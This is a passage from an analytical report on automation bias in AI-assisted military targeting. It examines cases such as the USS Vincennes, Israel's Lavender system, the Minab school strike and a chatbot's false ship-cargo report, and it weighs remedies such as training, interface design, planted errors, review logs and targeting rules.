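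High expected civilian casualties made Israeli participants less willing to rely on AI. This effect may not hold for a unit under fire. A brigade officer also has to consider that failing to approve a strike on a real launcher could get friendly soldiers killed, which could push the officer towards accepting a doubtful label.

Workload and habit probably increase reliance. Participants in these studies judged about a dozen cases, one at a time. The aircraft task became harder, but participants had no radio to answer and no queue of other targets. No one used a system long enough to grow comfortable with it after hundreds of correct labels.

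The accuracy of the advice may matter even more, since people watch a consistently reliable system less closely. In the aircraft experiments, wrong advice was about as common as right advice. Short experiments can hardly test a system that is almost always right. With an error rate of 1 per cent, about 90 per cent of participants would see no errors in ten rounds. Showing each person ten errors would take about 1,000 rounds, or more than five and a half hours at 20 seconds a round.

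Extra information could help people judge an AI's advice, or it could just lead them to approve more recommendations, including mistaken ones. In the Israeli study, it removed the gap between AI and human sources, but it is unclear from the published summaries whether participants became better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. According to the abstract, the information encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations", which is promising, but testing for better judgment would require recommendations that the researchers knew to be wrong.

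The most plausible reading is that people start out cautious about military AI, especially when civilians may die, and become less careful as the system proves useful and their workload grows. This would fit the new experiments and older research on monitoring machines. It is still a hypothesis, because nobody has followed the same officers from their first day with a system through months of routine use.

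### What the experiments leave out

The aircraft studies did not measure errors of omission. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the lack of an alert made them less watchful. The Israeli experiments tested how people respond to targets they are shown, not whether they look for ones the system missed. Some Australian clips had no labels, but a stranger appeared in every clip, whereas an officer may watch an empty screen for hours.

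The studies also tested individuals, but in practice several people handle each target, and each may rely on the others' checks. Kahn and colleagues propose team experiments to study how procedures affect trust in an algorithm. They also want to test non-commissioned officers and officers later in their careers, since cadets have little experience of command or war.

Researchers could fill several of these gaps with a long exercise. They could give a brigade staff thousands of detections over several weeks, a small share of them wrong, and hide some real targets from the software. They could record what the staff opened, how long each check took and which mistakes got through. Some staff would need to do the same work without AI so that researchers could compare how many targets were missed with and without it.

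## Wartime cases of machine output and human error

Wartime cases involve the workload and danger that the experiments left out, but they have no control group, and the people who know most about a mistaken strike often have reasons to keep quiet. To diagnose automation bias, an investigator needs to know what the software showed, what other evidence the operators could see, and how heavily they relied on the software. The public record rarely includes all three. In the best-documented case, which is nearly forty years old, the machine's output was mostly correct.

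### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used, and was bound for Dubai. The Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, and its crew believed that an F-14 fighter was diving towards the ship.

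Recordings from Aegis, the ship's air-defence system, which Navy investigators examined afterwards, showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code, as an airliner would. But crew members in the combat centre called out that it was descending. One operator had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the operator had left the identification equipment aimed at the airport after the airliner moved away. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat. The commander of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had followed the same aircraft and judged it harmless.

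The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably led crew members to distort the data without realising it. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, since the crew discounted correct machine output in favour of what they expected. Algorithm aversion doesn't fit well either, because the crew thought they were reading Aegis correctly and nothing suggests that they distrusted it.

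The display was easy to misread. The large screens didn't show altitude, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read a number on a small display, remember it and compare it with the next one. Later analysts noticed that the system had given the airliner a new track number during the encounter and reassigned the old one to a descending American aircraft. Anyone who typed in the old number would have seen the American aircraft's altitude instead. If that happened, the crew accepted a machine reading without checking which aircraft it described, and the case does involve some automation bias. In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, by contrast, the machine's classifications were wrong.

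### A vehicle in Barisha, 2019

In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports that most surveillance was trained on the compound, and that Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a farm worker who survived, said the three men inside were going home from an olive press. The other two died, and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

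If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road, but a person had to judge whether it was hostile. We don't know whether the commander gave the detection extra weight because it came from software or would have attacked just as quickly after a call from a drone operator, so calling this automation bias would be a guess. The case does show that detecting more objects isn't always an improvement, since the three men would probably have reached home if Maven had missed the vehicle as the human observers did.

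Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven's algorithms arrived there in December 2017. This doesn't show that the software caused the deaths, because President Trump had relaxed the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, the number of strikes grew sharply, and the Pentagon keeps secret which ones used Maven. But the record doesn't support the claim that AI made those strikes safer.

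### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used two systems that people often confuse. Lavender concerns suspected militants, while Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to attack.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and Local Call for an article in April 2024. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. By their account, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct, and the army then approved wide use of the list. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites this reporting as a case in which overreliance may already have led to civilian casualties.

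If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. A check of the target's sex would catch a mistake only when the system had marked a woman, so it would miss nearly all of the 3,700.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, since a database can produce a ranked list and tired officers may have skipped the required checks. But the two sides contradict each other on whether a person's place on the list was enough to justify an attack. The officers described their own conduct in unflattering terms, which makes them more credible, but nobody outside the military can compare their testimony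 with the system's records.

Later accounts put more of the blame on commanders. Kahn and colleagues point to the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. The officers in the earlier 2024 article had given a similar limit of 15 to 20 for attacks on low-ranking militants. People set these limits, and even if Lavender had identified militants perfectly, bombs would still have hit homes with their relatives inside.

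The reported 20 seconds per name also looks like a choice. At that rate, one analyst working ten hours a day could check 37,000 names in three weeks. At three minutes per name, 20 analysts working the same hours would need a little over nine days, which an army at war could surely manage. Proper verification might require an hour of reading intercepts for every name, which would take those 20 analysts half a year. A commander who wants the whole list within weeks has to accept shallow checks or find many more analysts.

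Automation bias may have played a part. One officer trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and added that "the machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." This suggests the misplaced trust and handing over of responsibility that Skitka and colleagues found in their students. The officer's preference was also considered, and perhaps reasonable if grieving soldiers make worse decisions. But if commanders knew about the 10 per cent error rate and approved the list anyway, the main cause was their policy. More sceptical analysts would not have had the time, or perhaps the authority, to change the result.

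### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, killing 156 or 157 people by the best current counts. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (YAC News, 2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission put the toll at 156 or more. An earlier figure from Iranian state media, 168 children and 14 adults, now looks too high.

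American databases listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been part of a base, but by 2017 a wall apparently separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. A 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

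One analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool wasn't linked to the target database, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, adds that staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. The target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its replacement is years behind schedule, although GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, so the outdated Minab record was not an isolated case.

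The Pentagon has been slow to explain what happened. Within a week it completed the first two stages of a damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reports that by early July leaders had still not ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. An official replied that an independent investigation had replaced that stage, and that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had received the investigation's findings in April and needed to look further. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. Newsweek reported in late November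 that the Pentagon had still not released it.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, though Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile.

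### Maven's part in the Minab strike

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated records and contradictions in the intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this, and Palantir added such checks only after the strike.

If the officials are right, this is the clearest wartime example of automation bias so far. It was an error of omission, because users took the lack of a warning to mean the record was sound. But the account comes from anonymous officials describing a review the public can't read. Blaming a few users for trusting software may also be more comfortable for the Pentagon than blaming an intelligence system it had neglected for decades.

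A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company wasn't responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had failed. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. This is consistent with what the officials said, since software can work as designed while its users expect it to do something it wasn't designed to do. But these statements leave open what Palantir and the military had told those users about the checks that Maven didn't perform.

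In March, before the investigators submitted their findings, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a rival explanation from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They said the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that staff select and study in advance. It was probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades, with lawyers scrutinising the entries, and reviewers would have looked at it again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. On this view, AI might have saved the school, because software that compares old and new satellite images could have spotted the walls. Klare reports that officials quoted in the New York Times that month also thought new technology was an unlikely cause.

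The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines do. People made the mistake in the database, and others may later have expected Maven to catch it. The September account deserves more weight on the second point because its sources took part in the review.

Several facts that are not public would settle how much of the failure was due to automation bias. Nobody has said publicly whether Maven's screen showed the age of the record, or what the last reviewers opened before they approved the target. It is also unclear whether anyone started target vetting, an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. The role of Claude, which was part of Maven at the time, is also unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told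 an interviewer in June that he did not know what part, if any, the model had played, according to The Next Web.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story in September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo.

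Armed troops were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air before officials looked into the report and found that the analyst had used AI, according to CNN text quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The military then called the operation off. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The summary in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes the discovery to an analyst instead of officials, which seems to be a misreading.

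The story relies on four anonymous sources, not all of whom confirmed every detail. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. The published accounts don't name the chatbot or quote the analyst's question.

Keating says the episode appears to be a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible for the analyst, who presumably had the manifest and could have checked the chatbot's answer against it. But Keating also notes that nobody has explained exactly how the analyst used the chatbot. The manifest may have listed industrial materials under technical or trade names that the analyst didn't know enough to check. In that case, the mistake was sending out an answer that nobody in the office could verify, which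 is bad practice with any source.

The diagnosis of automation bias fits the commanders less well. They acted on what looked like an analyst's report, and they couldn't have trusted the chatbot too much unless someone had told them about it. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see its origin. Commanders who see an analyst's name on a report may not realize that it contains a machine's guess, much as people who see an approved label on the brigade's map may not realize that the detection was uncertain.

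Officials caught this mistake, so a supporter of these tools could fairly say that human review worked, although it worked very late. The public also hears mostly about errors that killed people or nearly started a war. CNN would not have heard about similar reports that officials corrected at their desks, or about false reports that nobody noticed. The case therefore shows that this kind of failure happens, but not how often.

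### A thousand targets in a day

Critics of the Iran campaign often point to its speed. Bloomberg Law's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. The first figure averages one target every 86 seconds, which seems far too fast for anyone to check the targets.

That would be true only if one person reviewed every target in turn. With 20 reviewers working in parallel, each would have 29 minutes per target. The table gives the time for other numbers of reviewers, and for the average pace of the first 38 days, when US forces hit about 13,000 targets. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets.

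| Reviewers on duty | Time per target, first day | Time per target, 38-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 100 | 2.4 hours | 7 hours |

These figures hold only if the reviewers never stop. Staffing 20 desks around the clock in ten-hour shifts takes 48 people, and each target may need several specialists.

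Many of the first day's targets had also been on lists for months or years, so staff could have checked them long before the war. After the first day, the pace fell to a few hundred targets a day, which is consistent with the prepared list running down but also with a force firing its readied missiles first. The time between strikes is therefore weak evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed a fixed building. For a mobile launcher found that morning, however, staff have to fit the whole review between the detection and the strike.

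Bloomberg's sources said speed still mattered at Minab because the pace left less time for additional confirmations. Maven had cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes. Commanders can use the time saved to check targets or to strike more of them, and the administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. Yet finding the school on an online map would have taken only a minute or two, and comparing old and new satellite pictures perhaps ten more. Even the 20 reviewers in the example had time for both checks, but somebody would have had to tell them to do them.

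Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The arithmetic supports a narrower warning, that approval protects civilians only if the approver has time, relevant evidence and a duty to look at it. A large enough staff can meet these conditions even at 1,000 targets a day.

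### Bad data, rules and too few staff

Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and across the Defense Department such teams had lost roughly 90 per cent of their staff. No one from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. If each review took half an hour, the one remaining person would have needed 500 hours, or fifty ten-hour days, to review the first day's targets. The old team of ten could have done it in five days, which was feasible for targets on a long-standing list.

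AI didn't cause all of this decline. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who helped found Project Maven, said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 it was hard to find people to do it. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame*, he also warned that people may rely too much on machine output and cut short their own review, a risk that grows when staff are short of time.

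Bad data was a more basic cause of the Minab strike than over-reliance on Maven. If someone had corrected the Minab record in 2019, the site would presumably have come off the list, however much Maven's users trusted the software. More sceptical users who saw only the old record and old imagery might well have approved the strike anyway. Over-reliance probably removed one of the last chances to catch the error, and a properly staffed review would have offered another.

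The same exercise gives different answers for other cases. Stricter limits on civilian deaths in Gaza would have saved people whether or not officers believed Lavender. For the Chinese ship, a more sceptical analyst who knew the subject might have been enough. On the Vincennes, a screen that showed "climbing" in plain letters might have helped more than any change in the crew's attitude to machines. Across these cases, telling operators to be more careful would fix only a small part of the problem.

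These are judgments about what probably would have happened, and the investigators' unpublished records could change them. If Maven's logs showed that reviewers at Central Command could have opened a recent picture of the playground with one click and didn't, over-reliance would look much more important than it does now.

### Volume and restraint

Finding more targets can lead to more destruction even if no operator has automation bias. International humanitarian law forbids some attacks, such as deliberate ones on civilians, but it doesn't require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies leave many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they can't find or reach them. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that AI weakens this last limit. They say an army that can find far more lawful targets will tend to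 attack more of them, which erodes a principle of restraint in the law itself.

They offer this as theory, but an example from Israel shows what such growth might look like. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that during the fighting in May 2021 a new system produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. By that account, Israel was striking as many of the new targets in a day as it had once identified in a year. It didn't attack the other half, so something other than the number of targets still limited its strikes. Kochavi was praising the system, and his figures don't show how important each target was.

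The argument is strongest where finding targets is the bottleneck, as it seems to have been in Gaza. Where an army is short of aircraft or missiles, a longer target list changes which targets it hits more than how many. Cooper described the start of the Iran campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, but Maven is only one possible reason, since the plan and the available forces also differed. Armies levelled whole cities in the twentieth century with paper target lists, and Shereshevsky leaves open whether a state in a bitter urban war would destroy much less without AI.

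Better accuracy could also offset some of the harm. If software helped an army tell barracks from schools, each strike would be less likely to kill civilians. Albergotti compares this to self-driving cars that crash less often than human drivers. But the comparison fails because targeting software can also increase the number of strikes, while a safer car doesn't make its owner drive ten times as far. Albergotti concedes that automation could make deadly errors at scale.

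Shereshevsky and Shany suggest tightening the rule on proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Courts and commanders could presume that a strike planned with AI is illegal if the expected harm exceeds a fixed number, or allow such harm only for high-value targets. Someone would have to define "high-value", and an enemy who knew the number could station troops among just enough civilians to exceed it. A fixed limit would also depend on the estimate of how many civilians are present. For the school in Minab, which the database listed as a military facility, that estimate might have been close to zero.

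## Ways to make operators check machine output

A brigade officer with forty detections to review needs a reason to question a "launcher" label and a quick way to check it. Training, screen design, staffing and rules can all help. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on military targeting staff, so most of the evidence comes from pilots, radiologists and volunteers in laboratories.

### Training on known errors

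An officer who knows that the detector mistakes tractors for launchers in snow can concentrate on checking detections in snowy fields, whereas a general warning that software makes mistakes gives no indication of where to look. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, training about both kinds of error reduced errors of commission (following wrong automated advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the automation didn't flag).

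People seem to learn more from experiencing failures than from hearing about them. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained people to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated diagnostic aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail, though they still didn't check everything. A course that showed only failures could cause algorithm aversion in officers, so trainees should see plenty of correct labels too.

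Adding warnings to the software is no substitute for training. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and sent them an update with more prominent alerts to keep drivers attentive. Kahn and colleagues point out that drivers got no training with the update, only a written summary they could skip. Four months later the US road-safety regulator opened a new investigation that also covered the update.

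Giving each of Maven's more than 100,000 users one day of training would take more than 100,000 working days, and some lessons become outdated when engineers replace a model. It makes sense to start with the people who prepare and approve strikes. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to introduce an AI curriculum that includes the technology's limitations. A general course like this is useful, but it won't teach anyone which vehicles a particular detector confuses.

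### Source, age and confidence

Officers at Central Command reportedly didn't compare the Minab record with current imagery before creating coordinates for the strike, according to Just Security. A date beside the site's label might have made someone look again. But staff had reviewed the building several times, so a "last reviewed" date could have looked recent even though the observation behind the label was about ten years old or more. The screen should instead show when someone last saw evidence of what the building was for.

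Showing a decision aid's confidence helped pilots in a 2006 flight simulator study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter. Instructor pilots used the aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. Some knew only its overall reliability, while others saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group stalled less often and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. A badly calibrated score could instead discourage checking, because an officer who sees 0.95 may not open the video.

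Intelligence reports need the same information. If commanders had read in the report on the Chinese ship that a chatbot identified the cargo, they would have had a reason to ask for the manifest before sending aircraft. But a bare "AI-assisted" tag will soon appear on nearly every report, and readers will stop noticing it. A sentence explaining what the software did and what a person checked is harder to ignore and takes the analyst perhaps a minute to write.

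### Answering before the machine does

Software could show the officer the drone video without a label, ask what the vehicle is, and reveal the machine's label, "launcher", only afterwards. The officer would then have an independent opinion to compare with it.

In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested ways to keep people from relying too much on an AI that helped them choose healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that made participants think first, including one that asked for their own answer before showing the AI's, reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants liked these designs least, which may explain why software companies rarely offer them.

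People can also become too attached to their first answer. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found in 2022 that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with that advice less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

In the aircraft experiments, West Point cadets and civilians also gave a first answer before they saw any advice. That may be part of the reason the cadets accepted few wrong answers, and they might accept more from a system like Maven, where the label is on the screen from the start.

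Operators cannot give an independent answer for each of millions of detections a day, so the method is practical only for the much shorter list of proposed targets.

### Explanations

More detailed information eliminated the Israeli participants' preference for human intelligence over AI. This helps if the AI's recommendations are good, but an explanation can also make a bad recommendation more convincing. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people AI help with judging the tone of product reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

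Officers benefit most from explanations they can check in seconds. If the software points to "a long tube on the roof" and marks the place in the picture, the officer can look and see that the tube is a tractor's exhaust pipe. An explanation like "activity consistent with a missile unit" is much harder to disprove. Designers could also have the software show the best evidence against a label next to the evidence for it, though this would give a busy officer more to read.

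### Planted errors

A headquarters can plant false labels and count how many its staff miss, which it can't do with real errors. Airports do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. If staff catch 30 of 50 planted errors, they probably catch between 45 and 75 per cent of errors of that kind. This gives the commander an estimate of the share caught, which is the hardest number to obtain in the formula for errors passed.

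Planted errors may also keep people alert, because rare things are easy to miss. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search pictures for tools. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

The fakes add a modest amount of work. If 40 of a day's 2,000 recommendations are fakes, checking them at three minutes each takes two hours. But a fake launcher that reaches the gun crew could get someone killed, so the software must keep the fakes inside headquarters and delete each one once the officer has decided. The fakes also need to resemble the system's real mistakes. Otherwise, officers may learn to spot them and check the real recommendations less carefully.

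### A second reviewer

If two reviewers work independently and each catches 60 per cent of errors, together they catch 84 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84). If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and catches only a tenth of the errors the first missed, together they catch 64 per cent, with up to twice the labour of a single reviewer. Skitka's pairs of students, who sat together, did no better than students working alone.

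Reviewers who consult the same source are not independent. Ten people reading the outdated Minab record would probably all have concluded that the site was military. It is better to give the second reviewer a recent image without the database label and ask "What is this building?" instead of "Do you approve?" This takes longer, and some sites may have no recent image.

### Logs and incident reports

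A useful log records what was on the screen, what the reviewer opened, how long the review took and who approved the target. With such logs, investigators could tell whether someone ignored contrary evidence or never had any. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, argues that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the result afterwards. Lewis told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that militaries don't get software features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

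A reporting system that passes on accounts of near misses, such as the one with the Chinese ship, can help other headquarters learn the same lessons without any deaths. It works only if people use it, and analysts who expect punishment for honest mistakes have a strong reason not to report them.

Logs are limited evidence of checking, because an officer can open a video just to have it logged and not watch it. Logs can also be wrong. In Britain's Post Office scandal, faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Kahn and colleagues treat the scandal as a case of automation bias because officials believed the software's records despite substantial evidence that they were wrong.

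### Limits on caseload

These checks only help if officers have time to do them. A commander can limit how many targets one person reviews in a shift, or set a minimum time for each. In the first 38 days of the Iran campaign, US forces struck an average of 342 targets a day. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 171 hours a day, or about 17 people working ten-hour shifts. That is a small number for a military with 100,000 Maven users, though few of those users are trained to vet targets.

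No experiment has established the right limit for this work, and any limit creates pressure for exceptions. If urgent targets are exempt, more and more targets will be labeled urgent. The rule also has to state what happens when reviewers fall behind. If unreviewed targets pass automatically instead of waiting, the limit protects the reviewers but not the people on the ground.

### What changed in Maven after Minab

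According to Keating, Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Palantir had upgraded Maven to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's report, describes dozens of changes by Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. The software now flags anomalies and contradictions, and helps analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

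Such a check could well have saved the school in Minab, because the school's painted walls and website contradicted the database. The check could have turned up the analyst's 2019 note only if engineers had first connected the tool that held it.

An automatic check cannot find a contradiction that isn't in its data. If a clinic moved into an empty barracks last week, and no image or website shows it, the old record will look correct. The check may also treat two databases as confirming each other when one copied the other. Maven can't correct the military's official databases, so unless a person follows up on a flag and fixes the record, the next planner may start from the same error.

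False alarms will be common too. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and that the check flags 80 per cent of wrong targets and 10 per cent of sound ones. The check would produce about 104 flags, of which four would be right, and miss one wrong target. These numbers are invented, because nobody has published the real ones. Investigating 104 flags is much less work than investigating 1,000 targets, but after twenty false alarms in a row an officer may start to dismiss new flags.

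Wrong targets that the system doesn't flag are the bigger worry. The absence of a warning is now some evidence that a target is correct, which it wasn't before the Minab strike. Users therefore have a better reason to trust unflagged targets and may be even less likely to check them.

### What the rules require

American rules leave most of these remedies optional. The main policy on autonomy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and to have controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment unless an exemption applies, according to DoD ManTech. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft studies and headed a Pentagon policy office when the directive came out, told Breaking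 Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

The directive binds the Pentagon's own staff, but it doesn't cover decision-support software such as Maven, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. In June 2026 President Trump's memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. By early December the Pentagon didn't appear to have published the update. The memorandum calls for rigorous oversight but also for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and it doesn't mention automation bias. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress fear the rewrite will weaken safety procedures.

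CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted that definition, the directive might cover Maven.

Congress may go further. A Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would create a repository of failures and near misses, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House version was less specific, and in the summer it was unclear whether the Senate's language would become law. The bill would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two thirds. No US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike causes grave civilian harm, according to Brian Hudson's commentary *America's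 AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that two international texts address automation bias directly. The United States launched the first, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, in 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it. The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons and calls for training that reduces the risk of automation bias, but it is not legally binding. The second, the working text of a UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, was still a negotiating draft when Kahn wrote in November 2025. Because it concerns weapons, it might not cover software that only recommends targets.

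The strongest binding rule, which predates this software, is the requirement in international humanitarian law that attackers do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. According to a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an army using AI in targeting must therefore also take steps to ensure the system is accurate and reliable. This seems right, since an officer can hardly verify a target with a tool whose error rate nobody has measured. But the word "feasible" lets commanders argue that there was no time.

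### The CSET and IAPS recommendations

In a 2024 study of automation bias for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues draw on cars, airliners and air defence. They recommend qualification standards for users, consistent design when makers upgrade a system, and regular reviews of an organisation's procedures. They compared Airbus and Boeing cockpits and found risks in both design philosophies, so they ask makers to apply one consistently and explain any departure from it.

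Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, focus on targeting. They propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision-support software and naming one person accountable for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets. People would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage, and the system would keep logs and a readable record of its reasoning. They also want a legal review of the software as a means of warfare, and training for commanders and technical staff as well as operators.

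The IAPS proposals would close the clearest gap in the American rules, but they include no estimate of how long a careful review takes or how many people it needs. Four ten-minute stages for each of 1,000 targets would take 667 hours, or 67 people working one ten-hour shift. If the accountable person has no power to slow the pace, the main effect may be to decide in advance whom to blame. CSET deals with this problem better because it asks whether an organisation's procedures match its goals, but its advice is much vaguer, and an army could review its policies every year without changing any.

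More human review doesn't always reduce errors. Kahn gives the example of F/A-18 pilots. The US Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Suppose a targeting system is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a reviewer corrects three of its five errors but overrules ten correct answers. Together, the system and the reviewer are right in only 88 cases. A commander may still prefer this if the three corrections save a family and the ten mistakes merely delay some strikes. The same result would be much worse in missile defence, where a ship can be sunk if the reviewer rejects a correct warning.

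### The cost in time

Commanders object that these checks give an enemy time to act. Adm. Brad Cooper said in March that AI does in seconds what used to take hours or days, and that a human always makes the final decision (Harding, 2026, *AI at war in Iran*). If the vehicle under the trees is going to leave in ten minutes, two three-minute reviews and a call to the drone team would use most of that time. If it is a real launcher, it could fire on friendly troops before the officer finishes.

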